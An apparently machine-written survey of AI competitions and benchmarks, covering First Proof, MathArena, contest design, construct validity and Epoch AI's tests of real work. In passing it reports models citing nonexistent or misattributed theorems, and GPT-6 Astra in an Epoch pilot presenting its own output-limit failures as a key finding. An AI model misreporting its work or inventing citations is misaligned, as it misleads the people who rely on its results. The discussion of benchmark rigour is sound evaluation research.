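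| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees per solution |

*First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* (Moskowitz) reports that AI systems together solved at least six of the first ten problems. But some solutions were almost impossible to check, and nobody could be sure how much the mathematicians using the systems had helped. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models.

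For the second batch, the organisers ran every system on their own cloud account, with no human help once a run had started. They gave the solutions animal names. Thirty referees then met at Harvard for two days to grade them. A solution passed if the referees found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. They could not fail a correct proof for bad writing or missing citations.

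### Six out of ten

| System | Problems solved | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 | 5.8 hours |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

The three university systems were programs that called public models repeatedly and used them to check one another's output. ProofCouncil, which relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved one more problem than that model did alone, at 27 times the cost. It might have solved a seventh, but OpenAI server errors kept it from submitting anything for Problem 6, which ChatGPT and Moonshot both solved. Momus also had technical problems during its run.

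Together the systems solved seven problems. The best attempts at two others needed major revisions, and no system came close to solving Problem 4, in geometry. ChatGPT's attempted proof of Problem 4 cited a theorem almost identical to the statement to be proved. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper does not contain it.

Problem 3 shows how much judgement the grading required. Several coins each land heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1. The task is to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. This condition fails, for example, at p = 0.4 with three equal weights, because at least two coins must land heads, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, less than 0.4.

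The human proof covered all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed the link to another conjecture that made that proof possible. It proved the statement for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a further family of fractions, where the result appeared to be new. Neither solution settles every p, but the referees accepted ProofCouncil's as correct and original.

The systems did best where a similar result had already appeared in print. Three of them solved Problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of these used Schwartz's labels in places without citing the paper. On Problem 5, by contrast, ProofCouncil produced a new argument that proved somewhat more than the authors' own. Referees noticed that many solutions worked through the routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hard ones, which made errors difficult to find.

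Castelvecchi (2026) reported the results in *Nature* under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. The human score was 10 out of 10 because the contest included only problems that somebody had already solved. No mathematician tried all ten in a day. The mathematicians who wrote Problem 6 had worked on it for four to five months in all, while ChatGPT and Moonshot each produced an essentially flawless proof within the 24 hours.

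The choice of problems also lowered the scores. Before the test, the authors tried their problems on several strong models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the final ten. The organisers dropped two candidates that turned out to follow quickly from published work. The score of six out of ten therefore comes from problems chosen to be hard for AI, and it might have been higher on a typical sample of small research problems.

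### Open problems solved since June

The June result covered only public models, which excluded Google's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It therefore did not show the limit of what AI could do, even at the time. In May, an OpenAI model had already solved an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős.

Much larger results followed within months:

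- By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. It concerns networks that stay connected when any single link is cut, and says that some collection of loops always covers every link exactly twice.
- In September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
- In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

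Each of these problems was far harder than any in First Proof. The solutions show what AI systems can achieve at their best, sometimes with a mathematician guiding them, but not how often they succeed, because the companies chose the problems and did not have to report failures. First Proof fixed its ten problems in advance and published every attempt, so its results give a success rate for the public models of May 2026. The organisers planned a third batch for August to October.

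### Borrowing new human contests

First Proof needed months of work from dozens of mathematicians. MathArena, run by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT in Sofia, gets new problems with almost no work by using contests that other people have already written for students. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests, usually within hours or days of each event.

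The contests also provided a test for contamination, with human results used to correct for differences in difficulty between years. If a model did as well as the top 10% of students in 2025, it should have done about as well as the top 10% in 2024. On AIME, a well-known American school contest, many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 problems than this would predict, and one scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems were less likely to be in the training data.

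Problems in a new contest may already be online in similar form. Balunovic and colleagues found this for eight of the 30 AIME problems of 2025, though most of the eight were easy. Some models also came out after the contests they were tested on. GPT-5, for instance, appeared about three weeks after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). MathArena marks such results on its leaderboard.

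### Right answers and wrong proofs

GPT-5 had the highest average of the models tested, 91.3%, on four contests that ask only for a final answer. It also scored highest on the IMO, which requires written proofs, but it earned only 16 of 42 points (38%), below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

The gap is partly due to IMO problems being harder than those in most of the other contests, and partly due to the marking. In the first problem of the 2025 IMO, solvers must find how many of the lines covering a triangle of points can be of a certain kind. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, which a solver could guess from small cases. That guess would earn full marks in an answer-only contest but very few at the IMO, where nearly all of the seven points are for showing why no other number works. GPT-5 averaged 2.3 points on that problem.

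The models had also learned habits that suit answer-only tests. Grok 4 often gave an answer with little explanation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes cited nonexistent theorems when it could not find a proof. Even the 38% relied on selecting from multiple attempts. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and then judged them against one another in a knockout tournament to choose which to submit. One of the human judges estimated that the scores would otherwise have been below 10%.

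As with First Proof, the public models were behind the companies' best, and the low proof scores of 2025 reflected the public models of that summer. In July 2025 unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved most of the same IMO problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

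## The designs compared

The contests differ in what they hide from teams, how much teams can prepare for the test, and what counts toward the score. In the table, "human help" means help given after a system starts its run.

| Contest | What is hidden, and until when | Room to tune to the test | Human help | What is scored | Comparable across years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | Route, until two hours before the start | Practice in similar desert | None | Finishing time | Roughly; the route changed |
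| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Missions, until five minutes before the start | Qualification event on the same base | None, apart from rescues | Time plus penalties | Held once |
| Robotics Challenge, 2015 | One surprise task, until the day | Replicas of the course | Operators throughout | Tasks done, better of two runs | No |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Programs, until the final | Little | None | Security, function and flaws found | Held once |
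| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | Planted flaws, until the final | Three practice rounds | None | Flaws found and repaired, adjusted for accuracy | Roughly; the rules changed |
| CASC | Choice of problems, until the start | Large public library | None | Acceptable proofs | Yes, by rerunning old provers |
| Planning competition, 2023 | Domains, until the run | Past domains | None | Problems solved, plan cost or speed | Yes, by rerunning old planners |
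| Reinforcement Learning Competition, 2008 | Test variants, until after the awards | Sample variants | None | Total reward | No |
| MineRL, 2020 | Meaning of items and actions, throughout | Goal known in advance | None; organisers retrained the agents | Items obtained | Weakly; the rules changed |
| Netflix Prize | Test ratings, until the end | Daily scores on similar ratings | Unlimited | Prediction error | Yes; one fixed test |
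| ImageNet | Test labels, throughout | Published validation set | Not controlled | Top-five error | Largely |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Private puzzles, indefinitely | Public and invented puzzles | None | Puzzles solved | Within this version |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Private games, indefinitely | 25 public games, unlike the private ones | None | Moves compared with people's | Within this version |
| First Proof, second batch | Problems, until the run | Almost none | None | Proofs that referees accept | No |
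| MathArena | Problems, until the human contest | Past contests | None | Answers, or marks for proofs | Only through human results |

### Secrecy, help and comparison

Most of these organisers hid only the test items. The planning competition, the polyathlon and ARC-AGI-3 also hid which domains or games would appear.

The contests also keep their problems secret for different lengths of time. Once CASC's problems are public, anyone can check the results, but developers can tune their provers to them. The ARC Prize Foundation can reuse its private games, but outsiders cannot inspect them for faults. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) see this conflict between reproducible and trustworthy results as unavoidable. They would treat a test of a generative model as leaked once anyone has put it online or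 sent it to a model over a network.

By that rule, the games that the foundation uses to test commercial models leaked in the first round, in March 2026. The rule is probably too strict, since a company would benefit only if it kept the games and trained on them. The contest winner, whose entry ran offline, also did well on a separate set of games, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of that year's rise.

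The bans on human help apply mainly during the run, so teams can build as much of their own knowledge into a system beforehand as they like. MineRL restricted this by retraining every agent from scratch, and the learning track of the 2023 planning competition did something similar. The Robotics Challenge, by contrast, let people supply judgement during the run.

Reusing a test makes scores comparable across years but usually makes the test harder to keep secret. Netflix used one test for almost three years, so its scores are directly comparable, but teams had all that time to tune their systems to it. First Proof replaces every problem, so its results can't be compared directly from one round to the next. CASC and the planning researchers compare systems from different years by running the old ones on new problems.

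Item response theory, a method from psychology that Hernández-Orallo (2016) describes in *AI Evaluation*, can help explain when an old system is a useful reference. In a simple version, a system of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a measures how sharply the problem separates weak systems from strong ones. With a = 1.5, a prover whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, which rises to 82% if the problem becomes one unit easier. For a prover three units below the difficulty, the same change raises the chance only from 1.1% to 4.7%. An old prover that has fallen far behind is therefore a poor gauge of changes in difficulty.

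With enough shared problems or systems, organisers could use such a model to put provers from different years on one scale. But the simple version assumes that a single ability determines success. That assumption fails in CASC's higher-order division, where one unchanged prover did better in 2024 than in 2023 and another did worse.

### Tasks and abilities

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes two kinds of test. A task-oriented test measures how well a system does a specified job, such as driving across a desert. An ability-oriented test estimates something that helps with many jobs, such as planning or learning. In both cases a system's average performance can be written as

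Φ = Σ p(μ) × R(μ)

where μ is a problem, R(μ) is the system's expected result on it and p(μ) is the problem's weight. For a job, the sponsor can say roughly which problems matter and how much. For an ability, nobody has the list.

Hernández-Orallo worries most that programmers can build the solutions into their systems. In what he calls the "big switch", a program recognises which problem it has been given and runs a method its programmers prepared. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average. They had seen the types of question beforehand, and they said the program was not intelligent. Hernández-Orallo concludes that public benchmarks "actually evaluate the researchers, not their systems".

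He grants that the planning competition tests something broader than one task. But a classical planner cannot detect when a situation calls for planning, so a person has to decide to use it.

This criticism applies less well to the systems of 2026. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 receives no instructions and has to work out that it needs a plan. But ability tests also consist of tasks, so developers can practise on similar ones, as they seem to have done with the first two versions of ARC. The IQ program is another example of this weakness, since IQ tests are ability tests.

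One response is to widen the set of tasks as far as possible. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of an agent's intelligence as its expected reward summed over all computable environments. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Nobody can calculate the sum, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The paper therefore proposes sampling games from a suitable description language and limiting the agent's computing time.

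Schaul and colleagues also separate learning from assessment. The agent practises for as long as it likes within its time limit, then switches irreversibly to the scored phase. In the 2008 helicopter contest, every trial flight counted towards the score, which discouraged exploration. Schaul and colleagues' format would have measured learning better, but it would not have counted crashes during practice, which may matter to a helicopter's owner.

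### The need for a winner

Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, argue that competitions are poorly suited to drawing general conclusions because they have to define how to win. Any definition favours some approaches and encourages overfitting. A benchmark can instead report how a method behaves under many conditions, without combining the results into one score. For example, the ranking from a contest that allows each program one second per move may not hold at ten seconds.

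Volz and Naujoks reviewed the competitions at a 2019 conference on games. Most of the contests used the game's own score, and each had its own software, which made it impractical to try the same set of programs in several of them. The two researchers still call competitions great drivers of research.

In *Challenge design roadmap*, Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) advise organisers to ask one main question and answer it with one metric. A formula that combines several questions may favour one of them or answer none of them well. For two main questions they suggest two tracks, as in the M5 forecasting competition, which had one track for exact forecasts and another for the uncertainty around them.

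An organiser can follow this advice and still answer much of Volz and Naujoks's objection by publishing the result on every problem. The planning organisers did so in 2023, so readers can see that removing one domain would have changed the winner of the satisficing track. The objection has more force against a vehicle race, where such detail is harder to get because each entrant drives the course once.

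### How neutral a contest can be

A competition protects against the self-assessment trap. Hernández-Orallo writes that machine learning researchers often pick 10 or 20 datasets from a public repository, compare their method with a few poorly tuned rivals, and report a win.

Sculley and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Kaggle, call competitions the gold standard for evaluating generative AI. They point to the steady supply of new tasks and to organisers' long experience of stopping cheats. Kaggle hosts such contests, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but they are open about failures. In a Kaggle contest to find artificial alien signals in radio data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so entrants could predict the answers from the files' timestamps. The artificial signals also had a lower numerical precision than the real background, which made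 them easy to identify. In another contest, on earthquakes, a research paper had already described the hidden test data, and a few teams found the paper.

These cases weaken the claim that contests are free of leaks. They also show that it is useful to have many entrants looking for an advantage, because they find flaws that the organisers missed. Such flaws may remain in a static benchmark for years.

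No contest can be neutral between all kinds of problem. Hernández-Orallo discusses the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that, under certain assumptions, all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. If all eight three-digit sequences are equally likely, predicting a repeat of the second digit is right in four cases, and predicting a change is right in the other four. One method can do better only if some sequences are more common than others.

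Hernández-Orallo points out that real problems are not spread evenly in this way, so some methods really are better in practice. But a ranking always depends on which problems the organisers think worth solving. The most they can do is choose problems without a particular method in mind. Commercial games such as Atari's help with this, though they bias the selection towards tasks people enjoy.

### Construct validity in two contests

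A construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks on a test of a construct. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give similar results. Discriminant validity means that the results distinguish that ability from others. In the simplest model, each score is the sum of a part due to the shared ability, a part specific to the test, and random error. If the shared ability accounts for half the variance in each of two tests, and nothing else links them, their scores will correlate at 0.5.

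CASC claims only to compare the capabilities of automatic provers. There is convergent evidence for this claim, since Vampire also beat E in an entrant's own trial, although its lead almost vanished on the small goals in the Sledgehammer division. There is also some discriminant evidence, because Twee, which specializes in equations, nearly matched Vampire on them. The main flaw, a minor one, is that the form of the proofs can decide a place, as it did between E and iProver in 2025.

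ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure something much broader, how efficiently a system learns. Another game provides some convergent evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But that game is public, and the models may have been trained on a lot of text about it.

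The discriminant evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is weaker. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 points when the software preserved the model's reasoning between moves, so the score partly measures memory. It is debatable whether memory is part of what the test is meant to measure. Chollet's definition also accounts for prior experience, which the score leaves out. CASC is therefore the more valid test of what it claims to measure, but ARC-AGI-3 could still be more informative about general capability.

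Researchers have begun to check language model benchmarks systematically for such problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and offers a checklist for benchmark designers. It warns that a weak link between a task and the ability it is meant to measure can misdirect research and policy. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart, it verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

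### Epoch AI's test of real work

Epoch also publishes an index that summarises each model's benchmark results in one number. This number is most informative when the same models lead on every kind of task, but often they do not. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Someone who chose a programming model by the overall index would therefore have picked Astra, although Fable scored higher on software engineering.

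Epoch tested how well models do actual jobs by giving them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. People graded the work against the requirements for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

The scores of newer models then diverged. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index. This is direct evidence that models with similar benchmark results can differ greatly in usefulness, at least to one employer.

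The size of the gap is uncertain because Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks. If two equally good models typically differed by 25 points on any one task, their average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The 17-point gap is a little over twice that, so chance alone probably does not explain it, but the true gap could be much smaller.

Another test of professional work ranked the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. "Real work" is also a construct, and a research group's jobs are a small sample of it.

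The choice of metric matters at least as much as the choice of tasks. None of the six models in Hong's study met the employee standard on any task, so all would have scored zero if Epoch had counted only finished work. The Remote Labor Index does count this way, measuring the share of freelance projects in which evaluators judge an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a share of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

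However, Epoch's zero depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. CASC similarly uses difficulty ratings to remove easy problems, so both results understate what the systems can do overall.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance in real work. Designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models for the test. Open-ended work also exposes other faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

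In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluator METR that models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This makes better models harder to measure, because human performance is less useful as an upper reference point.

### Entrants, prizes and shared code

A contest ranks only the systems that teams chose to enter and could afford to build. Escalante and colleagues quote Frank Hutter, a machine learning researcher who has entered and organised contests. In his experience, when several teams are skilled, the one with the most people and engineering drive often wins, and it is often unclear why one entry beat another. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, reliable engineering explained most of the gap between the finalists.

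The number of entrants also affects the winning score. The ARC Prize had nearly six times as many teams in 2026 as in 2025. If the teams' scores followed the same bell curve in both years, the larger field would raise the expected best score by about half a standard deviation, even though the teams had not improved. This effect cannot explain a rise from 24% to 91%, which would require a standard deviation of more than 100 percentage points, but it could easily explain a rise of two or three points in a closer contest.

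Limits on money and computing make a contest fairer to small teams but can exclude the strongest systems. The ARC Prize barred OpenAI's o3 in 2024, and First Proof's second batch admitted only systems built on public models. As another remedy, Hutter proposes fixing most of the system and letting teams compete on one part, such as the choice of settings. This would make it clearer why an entry won but would not reward a team for finding parts that work well together.

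The evidence that prizes steer research is mostly circumstantial. Planner developers have largely supported the parts of the planning language that past contests used. Escalante and colleagues note that contests with an open-ended question, such as how to make American football safer, attract far fewer entrants than prediction contests, which suggests that teams prefer a clear score. Volz and Naujoks warn that if journals accept only methods that improve a benchmark result, researchers will produce small modifications with small gains.

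Organisers can use the same incentives to encourage breadth. Escalante and colleagues suggest a prize that doubles with each additional track a team wins. If one track pays $10,000, a team that won four would receive $80,000, while four specialist teams with one win each would receive $40,000 in total. This encourages teams to enter several tracks, but a team could still enter a separate program in each unless the rules required a single system.

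Prize rules also affect whether anyone else can use the winning method. Some organisers, including those of the ARC Prize and the AI Cyber Challenge, require publication as a condition of the prize. On Kaggle, entrants often share working code while a contest is still running. Newcomers can then start from a good solution, but the entries become more alike, so the margins narrow and the final order depends more on luck.

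Withholding code does longer-lasting harm, because nobody can rerun the system later. For some early planners, all that survives is their scores on the problems used at the time.
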